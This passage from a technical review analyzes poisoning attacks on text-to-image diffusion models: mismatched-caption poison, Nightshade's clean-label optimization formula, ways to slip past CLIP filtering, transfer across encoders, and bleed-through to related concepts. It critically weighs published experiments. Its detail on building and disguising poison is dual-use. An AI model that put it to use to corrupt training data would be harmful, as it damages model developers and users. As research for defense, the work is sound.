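The rates come from automatic classifiers, except the result for 750 samples, which was about 85% with both CLIP and human raters. A clean Stable Diffusion 2.1 model failed the test used by Wu and colleagues about 9% of the time. Mismatched pairs raised this to between 83% and 92% across two image collections and three sets of captions.

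The FLUX result shows that a newer architecture and a larger model offer no protection by themselves. It is weaker evidence about realistic attacks, because a quarter of the training pairs were poison. The ImageNet test, with 50 samples per class, favored the attacker even more, because the update included no correct examples of those classes. The clean ImageNet model drew about 74% of its pictures correctly.

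In the CIFAR-10 experiment, by contrast, only 20% of the pictures were wrong, even though poison made up 37.5% of the samples for each affected class, a larger per-concept share than in either from-scratch test by Shan and colleagues. One likely reason is that CIFAR-10's clean data are unusually good. Its small pictures show little besides the named object, and every caption is the class label, so each clean sample directly counteracts the poison, which many web pairs do not. This fits the previous section's suggestion that poison gains some of its strength from the uneven quality of clean data.

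The CIFAR-10 figures are erratic, though. With four classes poisoned instead of two, 53% of the images for those classes were wrong. In the two-class run, the model generated the poisoned classes correctly more often than the clean ones. Ding and colleagues note that classifier accuracy varies widely across the ten classes, so a result for two of them depends heavily on which two are chosen.

The ImageNet experiment is more informative about a premise of the sparsity argument, that a model's pictures of a concept depend mainly on data about that concept. Poisoning 10 classes reduced accuracy on those classes to about 1%, but reduced accuracy on the clean classes only from 73.5% to 72.4%.

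Most of this evidence comes from one group at the University of Chicago. Separately, *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2025) found that poisoning could make a model produce unsafe images for harmless prompts such as "a photo of a cat", and that it had unintended effects on other prompts. This supports the idea that poison can attach the wrong pictures to everyday words, but the attack relies on a maliciously modified model, so it doesn't test whether planted web data would do the same.

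### Why styles were easier to poison than objects

Shan and colleagues found that attacks on art styles succeeded somewhat more often than attacks on objects. A plausible explanation is that a style is visible across the whole picture, in its colors, outlines and texture, while an object usually fills only part of it. The training loss covers every location in the latent grid, so when a caption says "cubism" and the picture is in another style, the network learns something wrong about the word from nearly every location. A cat captioned as a dog may occupy only a third of the grid, and the sofa behind it would look much the same in a picture of a dog.

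Styles may also need fewer examples than everyday objects. Verma and colleagues estimated lower thresholds for art styles than for politicians and celebrities in Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5. This support is only indirect, because the estimates concern learning from genuine images and compare styles with people rather than everyday objects.

Sparsity could also contribute, since some style words, such as "anime", are rarer in captions than words for common objects, such as "dog". Separating these explanations would require comparing styles and objects with equal numbers of clean samples. How raters judge pictures might also matter, since it's easier to agree on whether a picture shows a dog than on whether it is cubist.

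### Did rarer concepts fall more easily?

If sparsity makes poisoning feasible, the same amount of poison should do more damage to a rare concept than to a common one. Shan and colleagues tested this on 15 objects that differed in how frequently they appeared in the training data. The attack was more successful on rarer objects, and its success correlated strongly with semantic frequency but only weakly with word frequency.

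One would expect this pattern if clean pictures of related things help defend a concept. An attacker who looked only at word counts would therefore misjudge which concepts are easy to poison.

Fifteen objects are enough to detect a strong relationship but too few to measure it precisely. A correlation must exceed about 0.51 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level. Under standard assumptions, an observed correlation of 0.8 would be compatible with a true value from about 0.49 to 0.93, and an observed 0.4 with one from about −0.14 to 0.76. These ranges overlap, but because both frequencies were measured on the same objects, a direct comparison can be more sensitive than the overlap suggests. Even so, one or two unusual objects could change the ranking.

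The test also leaves out art styles, and it compares different objects instead of varying the amount of clean data for one. Rare objects may also be harder to draw, or look more like their destination concepts. A stronger experiment would remove some of the clean dog pictures, keep the poison and everything else the same, and test whether the attack on "dog" became more successful. The results for the 15 objects make the sparsity explanation more credible, but they don't show how much extra poison a concept needs when its clean data double.

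### The mismatch is easy to see

The main drawback of this method for an attacker is that each poison sample is visibly wrong. People can see that a picture of a cat doesn't match the caption "my dog on the beach", and software that measures how well text and image agree can detect the mismatch too. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) concludes that mismatched pairs are more likely to be detected and filtered out for this reason. Developers can already use CLIP as a filter. In one test by Wu and colleagues, it removed every mislabeled pair, along with 5% of the clean ones. Developers who replace web captions with machine-written ones may also remove the false captions without looking for them.

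The attacker could choose a destination closer to the poisoned concept, such as wolves for "dog", so that image and text disagree less, but the damage would also be less noticeable. Another way around the filter is the expired-domain attack that Carlini and colleagues described, in which the domain's buyer replaces an image after the dataset's creators have scored the original against its caption. A developer would have to repeat the check on the downloaded files, which should expose most of the poison because the check detects the same mismatch that teaches the model to draw a cat.

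## Poisoned images that still match their captions

Mismatched captions are visibly wrong, and an attacker has to get 500 to 1,000 of these samples into the training set. Shan and colleagues designed Nightshade to reduce both problems. For example, a Nightshade sample can pair a caption about a dog with a real photograph of a dog, faintly altered so that the model's image encoder maps it close to the latent of a cat. Such samples are called optimized poison, or clean-label poison because the caption appears to match the image.

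### What the alteration does

The model trains only on latents, while people judge the picture, so an attacker can try to change the latent a lot and the picture very little. This is possible because the encoder can magnify small changes. *Pixel is a Barrier* (Xue and Chen, 2024) reports that a change in the latent can be up to ten times as large as the pixel change that caused it. The attacker has to compute the alteration, because equally faint random noise would not push the latent toward anything in particular.

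Shan and colleagues treat this as an optimization problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert F(x_t+\delta) - F(x^a)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\cdot\max\left(\lVert\delta\rVert_{\text{LPIPS}} - p,\; 0\right)$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $t$ is the caption (not the noise step, as in the training loss), and $x_t$ is the real picture that goes with it.
- $\delta$ is the alteration, so $x_t+\delta$ is the picture the attacker publishes.
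- $x^a$ is the anchor, a picture of the destination concept.
- $F$ is the image encoder of a model the attacker has, and $F(x)$ is the set of features it produces for a picture $x$.
- $\lVert\delta\rVert_{\text{LPIPS}}$ is the size of the visible change. LPIPS is a measure of how different two pictures look, and it uses a trained network to approximate human judgment.
- $p$ is the budget for visible change, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily the penalty weighs.

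The first term is the squared distance between the altered picture and the anchor in the encoder's feature space. The second is zero while the visible change stays within the budget, and grows as the change exceeds it. The solution is a picture that still looks like the original dog but has features as close to the cat's as the budget allows. Computing one took Shan and colleagues an average of 94 seconds on a single graphics card.

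If the match were perfect, so that $F(x_t+\delta) = F(x^a)$, training on the altered dog image would have exactly the same effect as training on a mismatched pair, the cat image with the dog's caption. This is because the training loss depends on an image only through its latent. CLIP and image captioners use different encoders, which still mostly represent the altered image as a dog, so using them to check images against captions may not detect optimized poison.

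Disguising the mismatch between image and caption does not explain why the poison would be stronger. Even a perfectly disguised mismatch can teach a model no more than the same cat image, undisguised, with the same caption. A real alteration must stay within the perturbation budget, so the image's latent probably keeps some traces of the dog, which should make the poison weaker. If Nightshade needs far fewer samples, the reason must be the choice of captions and anchors, or some side effect of the alteration.

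### Why each sample might count for more

Shan and colleagues attribute the gain to interference among clean samples. Clean pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose, lighting and background, and their captions mention owners, gardens and brands as well as dogs. Each image-caption pair therefore updates the network's weights in a somewhat different direction, and much of the effect cancels out. An attacker can choose samples that update the weights in similar directions, so their effects add up.

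Nightshade uses captions that center on the poisoned concept. If a caption is about little besides a dog, most of what the network learns from it becomes associated with "dog". To find such captions, Nightshade ranks real ones by how close the model's text encoder places them to the concept's word. It then picks at random from the top of the list, so that a defender who knows the method can't simply reproduce the same set.

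All the samples for a concept also share one destination concept, for the reason given in the previous section. The anchor images are generated with a plain prompt such as "a photo of a cat". They show typical cats, which the generator already draws well, and they vary less than photographs would. The network only has to connect a familiar kind of picture to a different word, rather than learn a new kind.

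The earlier calculation split each sample's pull into a part that all samples share and a part that differs from sample to sample and partly cancels. If $m_p$ is the size of the shared part for a poison sample and $m_c$ for a clean one, then $n_p$ poison samples outweigh $n_c$ clean samples when

$$n_p\, m_p > n_c\, m_c, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n_p > \frac{m_c}{m_p}\, n_c$$

If the shared part of a poison sample were 50 times as large as that of a clean one, about 45 poison samples would balance the 2,260 clean ones related to an average concept in the model trained from scratch. The formula gives the ratio of $m_p$ to $m_c$ that interference would have to produce, but nobody has measured either quantity.

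Shan and colleagues inferred the role of interference from their results and report no direct test of it. They present interference as an intuition behind the design, and Shan repeats this unchanged in his dissertation. One direct test would be to compute the gradient of each clean and each poison sample for a concept and compare how well the gradients within each group agree. Another would be to change one ingredient at a time, for example by replacing the generated anchors with varied photographs of cats.

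The closest thing to such a comparison is a trial of poison made with Glaze, a tool against style mimicry. It took about 800 samples to work, roughly as many as poison made with mismatched captions. Like Nightshade, Glaze alters a picture so that its features move toward those of a target, but Glaze's target is a copy of the same picture in another style. Every sample therefore has a different target, which would explain the weak result under the interference account. The trial shows that moving a picture's features isn't enough to make strong poison, but it can't show which of Nightshade's other choices makes the difference, because the two methods differ in more than one way.

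The most informative missing experiment would pair Nightshade's dog captions with the generated cat images themselves instead of with altered dog images. If 100 of these mismatched pairs worked as well as 100 altered dogs, the gain would come from agreement among the samples. Ding and colleagues' ImageNet test had a similar design, but its update included no correct examples of the poisoned classes, so it provides little evidence of how well such pairs work when clean data is also present.

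Wu and colleagues suggest that the alteration itself may also strengthen the attack. Their attack alters pictures to mislead an image captioner, which then writes the false caption. In six comparisons on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the failure rate was 1 to 10 percentage points higher with altered pictures than with unaltered pictures that had false captions. The altered pictures also produced a higher training loss, which Wu and colleagues suggest leads to larger model updates. But the captions differed as well as the pictures, and the advantage almost vanished on larger models (94% against 93% on SDXL, and 99% against 100% on FLUX). An effect of this size could contribute to Nightshade's strength but couldn't account for most of it.

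Another explanation applies only when a finished model is trained further. The model already draws dogs well, so at first the clean dog pairs pull its weights in no consistent direction. They do little to counteract the poison until it has done some damage. This would help any consistent poison, including mismatched captions, so it can't explain the difference between the two methods. It may explain why finished models were almost as easy to poison as a small model trained from scratch.

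### How much poison was enough

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on the same concepts and models as before, and again used a CLIP classifier and human raters to judge the results. For each concept, they generated 1,000 pictures with a plain prompt. The 185 raters scored a sample of the pictures on a five-point scale, and the two lowest scores counted as a success for the attack. The clean models failed the classifier's test less than 8% of the time.

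With 50 poisoned samples, between 70% and 80% of the pictures were wrong. With 200, more than 84% were wrong for every model. In one series on SDXL, the classifier classified 85% of the pictures as wrong with 100 samples, 96% with 200 and 97% with 300. Shan and colleagues estimated that success takes about 100 samples, less than a fifth of the number needed with mismatched captions. These tests favored the attacker in one respect, because the poison was computed with a clean copy of the model under attack.

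The paper's figures are not fully consistent. Two other experiments with 200 samples on SDXL give 91% instead of 96%, and the updates are described as containing 100,000 clean pairs in one place and 50,000 in another. Neither discrepancy changes the main comparison, since mismatched captions had only a weak visible effect on SDXL even at 500 samples.

In continued training, 50 poison samples succeeded even though the related clean samples in a random update of 100,000 pairs would outnumber them about three to one. In the model trained from scratch, 50 samples made up about 2% of the data related to a concept. If the success rate of 70% to 80% holds for that model, the idealized formula implies that each poison sample had as much influence as roughly 105 to 180 clean ones. The same calculation gave 15 to 26 for mismatched captions. Both estimates are probably too high, for the reasons given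 earlier, but they share most of their errors, so the gap between them is more reliable than either number.

Success rates understate the damage because a picture can pass the classifier and still be useless. A dog with six legs and a badly misshapen car both counted as correct. When Shan and colleagues asked raters whether pictures that had passed were usable, the raters accepted only 40% after 25 poison samples and 20% after 50. Too few samples to make the model reliably draw cats instead of dogs can therefore still make most of its dog pictures unusable.

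At higher doses, the model usually generated images of the destination concept, not just distorted versions of the original. The attention maps in the first section, where the map for "hat" traced a banana, came from a model poisoned with 200 Nightshade samples.

The effect did not depend on the plain prompts used in the main tests. Shan and colleagues poisoned SDXL with 200 samples per concept and tried more than 300 prompts for each, with five pictures per prompt:

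| Kind of prompt | Example | Prompts per concept | Wrong pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | a photo of a dog | 1 | 91% |
| New setting | a dog in the Amazon rainforest | 20 | 90% |
| New viewpoint | back view of a dog | 4 | 91% |
| Artistic style | a dog in the style of Van Gogh | 195 | 90% |
| Changed property | a blue dog | 100 | 89% |

The researchers also took 20 prompts of more than 30 words from Midjourney's public showcase and inserted the poisoned concept into each. More than 80% of the resulting images were wrong, so a user can't avoid the poison by adding detail to the prompt. This is expected if the poison changes the meaning of the word itself, since every prompt still contains that word.

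### Poisoning a model the attacker does not have

The attacker computes each alteration with a particular encoder, but the developer may use a different one. Mismatched captions don't have this problem, since any encoder represents a picture of a cat as a cat. To measure the effect of a different encoder, Shan and colleagues built poison with each of their four models and trained every model on each set, using 200 samples per concept. The table gives the share of wrong pictures according to the CLIP classifier.

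| Attacker's model | Trained from scratch | Stable Diffusion 2 | SDXL | DeepFloyd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 96% | 76% | 72% | 79% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 87% | 87% | 78% | 86% |
| SDXL | 90% | 85% | 91% | 90% |
| DeepFloyd | 87% | 81% | 80% | 90% |

When the two models differed, the rate was between 72% and 90%. Poison built with SDXL transferred best. Shan and colleagues attribute this to SDXL being the stronger model, with features that generalize better. SDXL was also the hardest to poison with another model's samples. Even the lowest rate in the table is well above what mismatched captions achieved with 200 samples.

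In a later paper from the same laboratory, with four of the same authors, Wu and colleagues wrote that clean-label poison computed for one model is "likely to have low impact on other models", because an attacker must know the feature space of the model being trained to compute an effective alteration. They say this while explaining why a different attack would be useful, and give no measurement with it. The earlier experiment seems to contradict their claim, unless its models had similar feature spaces.

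Some of the models probably have similar image encoders. *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models* (2024) compared encoders on 100 photographs and found that those of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 produce very similar latents, while SDXL's encoder resembles PixArt-Σ's. In the paper's watermark attacks, transfer was better between models with similar encoders, but this similarity did not fully explain it. Shan and colleagues trained one model from scratch using the original latent diffusion model's training recipe, so its encoder may well be related to Stable Diffusion's. SDXL's encoder has much the same structure but was trained anew, which is consistent with SDXL's greater resistance to poison made with other models.

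Tools that protect pictures from editing or imitation offer further evidence, because they too work by shifting latents. *CAT* (2025) examined nine such methods and found distorted latents with all of them. Between close relatives, the alterations carry over fairly well:

- In *Safeguarding Text-to-Image Generative Models Against Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation* (2026), alterations built with Stable Diffusion 1.5's encoder still made a model based on version 2.1 worse at copying a style.
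- *DIA* (2025) found that alterations made for version 1.4 disrupted editing less in versions 2.0 and 2.1, but did so consistently.
- *Location Matters* (2026) used version 2.1 to protect photographs of faces. The protection carried over strongly to version 1.5. SDXL was the hardest case, but even there 69% of the generated pictures contained no detectable face.

The evidence on newer designs is more mixed. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) reports that alterations made on Stable Diffusion 1.4 often weaken on Stable Diffusion 3, but *BlurGuard* (2025) reports that its alterations made on version 1.4 remain effective on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. All these tools also have an easier task than Nightshade. They alter either the picture being edited or most or all of the pictures in a small training set, whereas Nightshade's poisoned pictures must affect the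 model even though clean pictures outnumber them.

There appears to be no published test of Nightshade images on the encoders of Stable Diffusion 3 or FLUX. Wu and colleagues' results on FLUX concern false captions, which don't depend on the encoder. FLUX's latents have 16 channels and the older models' have four, so poison aimed at an older encoder has no exact counterpart in FLUX. The rates in the table may not carry over to these newer models.

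In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained Stable Diffusion's encoder so that small changes to a picture would barely move its latent. They kept the latents of clean pictures close to the original ones so that the rest of the model would still work. They then trained a model on 10,000 image-caption pairs with varying amounts of Nightshade poison, testing eight combinations of poisoned and destination concepts. With the standard encoder, the attack succeeded easily even at low doses. It mostly failed with the retrained encoder, even when the alterations were strong enough for people to see plainly.

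The experiment supports the view that Nightshade depends on the encoder. It also shows that two encoders can produce very similar latents for ordinary pictures and very different ones for altered pictures, so comparing clean latents predicts transfer imperfectly. Lee and colleagues don't state which of the two encoders they used to compute the poison. If they used the standard one, they measured how badly the poison transfers to a changed encoder. If they used the retrained one, they showed that it resists poison even when the attacker has a copy of it.

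DeepFloyd's results are hard to reconcile with any explanation based on encoders. It is a pixel model, so it has no latent encoder for an alteration to exploit, yet poison built with the other models made 79% to 90% of its pictures wrong. Its first stage also works on pictures of only 64 by 64 pixels. Shrinking a 512 by 512 picture to that size averages blocks of eight by eight pixels, which should erase much of a faint pattern. That leaves a picture of a dog with a caption about a dog, and it isn't clear why training on that would produce cats. It is also unclear what served as $F$ when DeepFloyd was the attacker's model.

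Other work makes the DeepFloyd results more surprising. Xue and Chen applied the same kind of attack to latent and pixel models and measured how much it disrupted image editing using FID, which scores how far a set of images departs from a reference set. With a change of at most 8 out of 255 brightness levels per pixel, the attack worsened the score by 134 points for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and changed it by 3 points or fewer for two stages of DeepFloyd. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) similarly found that, within a latent model, the attack became much weaker when it acted on the latents directly and could not exploit the encoder.

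Neither study poisoned a model's training data with Nightshade, so neither refutes the DeepFloyd figures. But those figures are the only ones in the table that suggest transfer to a fundamentally different design, and the method as described gives no reason to expect them. Until another group reproduces them, the better-supported, narrower conclusion is that Nightshade poison transfers well between latent models with related encoders, and that Wu and colleagues' warning may hold for models whose encoders are unlike the attacker's.

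How much this limits an attacker depends on the target model. Someone who adapts an open model usually keeps its encoder, and an attacker can download the same one, so the poison needs little or no transfer. Developers of commercial models such as Midjourney don't publish their encoders, so an attacker would have to rely on the hidden encoder being similar to the one used to make the poison, which nobody outside the company can check.

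## Spread of the damage to related concepts

An attack on "dog" also changes the images a model generates for words the attacker never targeted, which Shan and colleagues call bleed-through. It damages near-synonyms and narrower terms, such as "puppy" and "husky", whose text vectors lie close to that of "dog". It also damages things that people associate with the poisoned concept. After they poisoned "fantasy art", the model also failed on prompts for a painting by Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist, although his name is far from "fantasy art" in text space.

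Bleed-through is separate from the general loss of quality that Ding and colleagues studied, in which attacking many concepts at once ruins images even for unrelated prompts.

### How far the damage reaches

Shan and colleagues measured the first form on SDXL, using 200 Nightshade samples per attack. They sorted 2,000 concepts by text distance from the poisoned one, the measure that also underlies semantic frequency, and counted how often a CLIP classifier labeled the generated images as wrong. The last column below multiplies the number of concepts in each group by how far the group's error rate exceeds 5%, roughly the rate for a clean model.

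| Text distance from the poisoned concept | Concepts | Wrong pictures | Equivalent number of ruined concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| zero (the poisoned concept) | 1 | 96% | 0.9 |
| nearest | 5 | 94% | 4.5 |
| near | 13 | 79% | 9.6 |
| farther | 52 | 36% | 16.1 |
| all the rest | 1,929 | 5% | 0 |

The last column adds up to about 30 for the untargeted concepts, so an attack on one concept did as much damage elsewhere as completely ruining 30 others. This damage was spread over 70 concepts, and more than half of it came from the 52 in the "farther" group, for which the model still generated most images correctly.

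The attack damaged the five nearest concepts almost as much as the poisoned one. The clean data must have included images whose captions named those five concepts, but these images gave little protection.

The steep decline with distance is more reliable than the total of 30 ruined concepts, which is uncertain for two reasons. A classifier may confuse puppies with dogs even in images from a clean model, so the true baseline for close neighbors could be higher than 5%. If it were 15% for the nearest 18 concepts, they would contribute about 12 to the total instead of 14. The larger uncertainty is in the 1,929 remaining concepts. Each percentage point of extra error among them would add the equivalent of 19 ruined concepts, and a table of rounded averages cannot rule out a change that small.

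### Why related words change together

The damage probably spreads through the cross-attention layers, which *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (2023) identifies as the place where words acquire their visual meaning. These layers multiply every word's text vector $c$ by the same two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$, to produce that word's key and value, so training that gives "dog" a new meaning also changes the weights used for "puppy".

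Orgad, Kawar and Belinkov (2023), in *Editing Implicit Assumptions in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, developed a method called TIME that changes only these matrices, which hold 2.2% of the parameters in Stable Diffusion 1.4's denoising network. TIME makes one prompt, such as "a dog", behave like a more specific one, such as "a green dog". It looks for matrices that give the first prompt the keys and values of the second, with a penalty $\lambda$ on the size of the change. The best solution has an exact formula. For an edit to a single word with vector $c$ and a desired value $v^*$, it follows that the value of any other word, with vector $c'$, changes by

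$$\Delta v(c') = \frac{c\cdot c'}{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lambda}\,\left(v^*-W_V c\right)$$

The bracket is the change the edit is meant to make for the original word, and the fraction determines how much of that change the other word receives. The fraction is close to one if the two words have nearly the same vector and zero if their vectors are at right angles. A training step on a poison sample changes $W_V$ in a similar way, and the same product $c\cdot c'$ controls the spread. However, the loss then sets the direction of the change, and many other weights change too.

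Orgad and colleagues tested 104 such edits with 24 pictures per prompt. The edited prompts produced the new property in 88% of pictures. Related prompts, such as "a puppy" or "a bulldog" after an edit to "a dog", did so in 69%, up from 12% before the edit. The researchers intended this spread, but the edits also affected nearby prompts that should have stayed the same, such as "a cat" or "a wolf". For these, the share of correct pictures fell from 90% to 68%.

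TIME uses no training pictures, so changing shared text weights alone can produce this kind of spread. The experiment doesn't show that poison works mainly through these weights. To test that, someone would have to poison a model, restore its original cross-attention matrices and check which concepts recover.

Research on concept erasure also suggests that damage spreads mainly to related concepts. Erasure methods change a trained model so that it stops drawing something unwanted, usually by redirecting the concept to a harmless one, much as poison redirects "dog" to "cat". Bui, Vu and colleagues (*Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, 2025) erased concepts one at a time and checked the effect on 25 others from five groups, including dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. Erasing "English springer" badly damaged the other dog breeds but left most of the other concepts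 almost unchanged.

Two concepts, "bell cote" (a small housing for church bells) and "oboe", were exceptions. The original model drew them recognizably only about 60% of the time, and they got worse whichever concept Bui and colleagues erased. Concepts that a model has learned poorly may therefore be at risk even from attacks on unrelated concepts. Many sparse concepts are probably learned poorly, and a few such cases would barely change an average over 1,929 distant concepts.

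Redirecting a concept to a close relative, such as one spaniel to another, did the least damage to other concepts. Redirecting it to something unrelated did about as much damage as redirecting it to an empty prompt. This fits the formula, since the bracket is generally larger when the destination is farther from the original concept. If poison behaves the same way, an attacker who turns dogs into bananas will damage more of the neighboring concepts than one who turns them into wolves.

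*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found much larger losses than Bui and colleagues did. It applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and tested them with 5,056 prompts about everyday objects, such as "small red metallic chair". Accuracy on concepts that should have survived fell from about 92% to between 53% and 68%, and the losses were greatest for concepts close to the erased one in CLIP's text space. For example, erasing "red car" also damaged "red bus". The average damage was probably so much higher because many of these prompts differ by only a word or two. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) still treats the problem as open, noting that even methods that edit only the part of the picture showing the concept can weaken similar categories.

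Erasure methods change weights directly, whereas poisoned data competes with clean data during training, so the percentages from one don't apply to the other. The resemblance between their effects still supports the claim that more closely related concepts suffer more damage.

Most of this work used older Stable Diffusion models. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (Kumar, Joly and colleagues, 2026) examined Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Infinity, which generates pictures piece by piece instead of removing noise. In all three, text information passes through a narrow layer between the text encoder and the part that draws the picture. Related words still share weights in these models, so bleed-through is likely. However, Kumar and colleagues replaced that layer with one that splits text into more distinct features, and could then disable single concepts with less damage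 to the rest than earlier methods caused. This suggests that the newer models keep related concepts separable to some degree, but experiments are needed to show how far poison would spread in them.

### Links that text distance misses

Text distance can't fully explain how the damage spreads. The distance between "dog" and "husky" is the same in both directions, but Bui and colleagues found that erasing one concept could damage a second more than erasing the second damaged the first. Text distance also doesn't predict the damage to prompts that name Michael Whelan.

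The association between Michael Whelan and fantasy art may lie in the images rather than the prompt text. A model trained on his paintings would probably use many of the same internal features, such as those for dragons, lighting and painted surfaces, to draw "a painting by Michael Whelan" and "fantasy art". Poison that changes how the network builds those features would affect both prompts, however different their wording. If so, someone who wants the poisoned style can't reliably get it back by naming one of its artists.

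An attacker can widen the spread by choosing captions more broadly. In a variant of their attack, Shan and colleagues took captions from the region of text space around the concept instead of requiring its exact word. For "dog", these could include captions about puppies or hounds. The poison then affects some related concepts directly, as well as through shared weights. If the number of samples stays the same, the attack on "dog" itself is probably weaker, because fewer samples contain the word.

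### Side effects in a separate attack

*On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* provides evidence from outside the Chicago group. The researchers fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 20 variants of a hateful cartoon meme, each captioned "a photo of a cat", and the model then generated the meme when prompted for a cat. With one of the four memes they tested, the meme's features also appeared in images of dogs, trucks and airplanes.

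To explain this, the team measured how similar two concepts are in the model's output. They generated 100 pictures per prompt with the clean model, turned them into vectors with BLIP, an image-text model, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs with one picture from each set. Even cats and trucks, the least similar pair that included "cat", scored about 60%. The more similar a concept was to the poisoned one, the more its pictures resembled the meme. Because this measure compares pictures instead of words, it could in principle also detect a link like the one between Whelan and fantasy art.

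The ranking held in every case the team tried, with "cat" or "dog" as the poisoned concept and four different memes. But each case compares only three untargeted concepts, which would appear in the right order by chance one time in six. The cases also use the same model and the same few words. The result agrees with the much larger SDXL table but adds little precision to it.

Trucks and airplanes suffered in this study, whereas distant concepts in SDXL seemed untouched. The training data may explain the difference. The basic attack in this study trained the model for 40 passes over poison alone, while Shan and colleagues mixed their poison with tens of thousands of clean pairs or more, and clean pictures of trucks would have counteracted the damage. The prompts may also have contributed, because every poison caption and every test prompt began with "a photo of a", so some of the damage to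 trucks could have come from those shared words. The researchers got nearly the same result for "cat" when they varied the template, which shows that the attack doesn't depend on it, but they didn't test whether varying it would reduce the damage to trucks.

They also found that repairs spread. Adding one correctly captioned dog picture to the 20 poison samples was enough to make the model draw real dogs again, and trucks and airplanes recovered as well. Ten pictures of cartoon cars did not help dogs, which still resembled the meme about as closely as cats did. A correction, like an attack, seems to carry over mainly to similar concepts. This fits the earlier finding that semantic frequency predicted the success of attacks better than word frequency did, because the link between related concepts that lets poison for "dog" damage "puppy" also lets pictures of puppies help defend "dog".

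### An analogy from attacks on the text encoder

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, looked for similar spread after a different kind of attack. In their main experiments, the attacker changes only the weights of Stable Diffusion 1.4's text encoder, so that a hidden trigger in the prompt produces a chosen style or object. Prompt-specific poison works through the training data and can damage other parts of the model, so the comparison is only an analogy.

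Chen and Zhu measured semantic drift, which is how far the attack moved the text vectors of prompts that did not contain the trigger. When the trigger stood for a black-and-white style, prompts about that style drifted 9.4 times as far on average as unrelated prompts, and their pictures matched the prompts less well. For example, a request for a black-and-white photo of a cat could produce a color picture. When the trigger stood for a dog, the ratio was only 1.5. Pictures for dog-related prompts showed no significant loss of fit on average, although the worst-affected tenth did somewhat worse than the worst tenth for unrelated prompts.

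If prompt-specific poison follows the same pattern, attacks on styles should spread more widely than attacks on objects. The Whelan example is consistent with this prediction, but it is a single case.

Chen and Zhu also ran a small test closer to ordinary poisoning, in which they trained a diffusion model on 100 pet pictures with mismatched captions. They call the attack Nightshade, although the pictures are unaltered. Prompts about cats again drifted more than unrelated ones, and the images generated from them matched the prompts less well.

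### Harder for users to avoid, easier for developers to notice

Bleed-through makes the attack harder to get around. A user who asks for a dog and gets a cat might try "puppy" or "husky" next, but this hardly helps, because 94% of images for the nearest concepts are also wrong. Prompts far enough away in text space to avoid the damage generally describe something other than the dog the user wanted.

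The same spread gives a developer more chances to notice a problem. If a developer tests 100 of the 2,000 concepts at random, the chance of including the poisoned concept is 5%, but the chance of including at least one of the 19 concepts with an error rate of 79% or more is about 62%. A developer who found several failures among related words would also have a better idea of where to look in the training data.

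A developer who tracks only an average could still miss this damage. Across all 2,000 concepts, the error rates in the table average 6.6%, compared with 5% for a clean model. Chen and Zhu argue that standard tests hide local damage because any one concept makes up a tiny part of a general set of prompts. In the TIME experiment, for example, nearby prompts lost 22 percentage points of accuracy, while the model's FID score on a standard set of captions improved slightly, from 12.67 to 12.10.

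Artists who use the attack to deter scraping may succeed even if a developer discovers the damage after training, because the developer still has to pay for the repair. An attacker who wants people to keep using the poisoned model, however, needs the damage to stay narrow. In the meme study, the FID score rose from 40.4 to 91.9 in one case, which could alert the owner of an image service before release. The single correct dog picture lowered the score to 49.4 but also made the pictures for "cat" resemble the meme somewhat less.

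## Loss of general image quality when many concepts are poisoned

A few attacks can work in the same model without interfering with each other. Shan and colleagues poisoned a model so that "dog" produced cats and "fantasy art" produced impressionist paintings, using 100 samples for each attack. A prompt that named both produced a cat in an impressionist-like style. But under hundreds of simultaneous attacks, the model stops producing usable images even for prompts that nobody targeted. Ding and colleagues call this model implosion.

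### Scores for the whole model

Shan and colleagues picked nouns at random from the training data and attacked each with 100 Nightshade samples. They then generated 20,000 pictures from the captions of MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, and calculated two scores.

The alignment score is the average CLIP similarity between each picture and its prompt. FID, short for Fréchet inception distance, ignores the prompts and compares the generated pictures as a group with real photographs. A network turns each picture into a vector of features. If $\mu_r$ and $\Sigma_r$ are the mean and covariance of these vectors for the real pictures, and $\mu_g$ and $\Sigma_g$ are those for the generated ones, then

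$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The first term compares the average pictures of the two groups, and the second compares how the pictures vary. A lower FID is better. A model that drew flawless cats for every dog prompt could keep a good FID but would score worse on alignment, so each score can reveal failures that the other misses.

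| Model | Poisoned concepts | Poison fraction | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| SDXL | 100 | 9% or 17% | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| SDXL | 250 | 20% or 33% | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| SDXL | 500 | 33% or 50% | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| Trained from scratch | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 17.2 |
| Trained from scratch | 100 | 1.0% | 0.29 | 22.5 |
| Trained from scratch | 250 | 2.4% | 0.27 | 29.3 |
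| Trained from scratch | 500 | 4.8% | 0.24 | 36.1 |
| Trained from scratch | 1,000 | 9.1% | 0.22 | 44.2 |
| Random noise | – | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

The poison fractions are calculated from the numbers of samples. SDXL has two fractions because it is unclear whether its clean update used 100,000 or 50,000 pairs.

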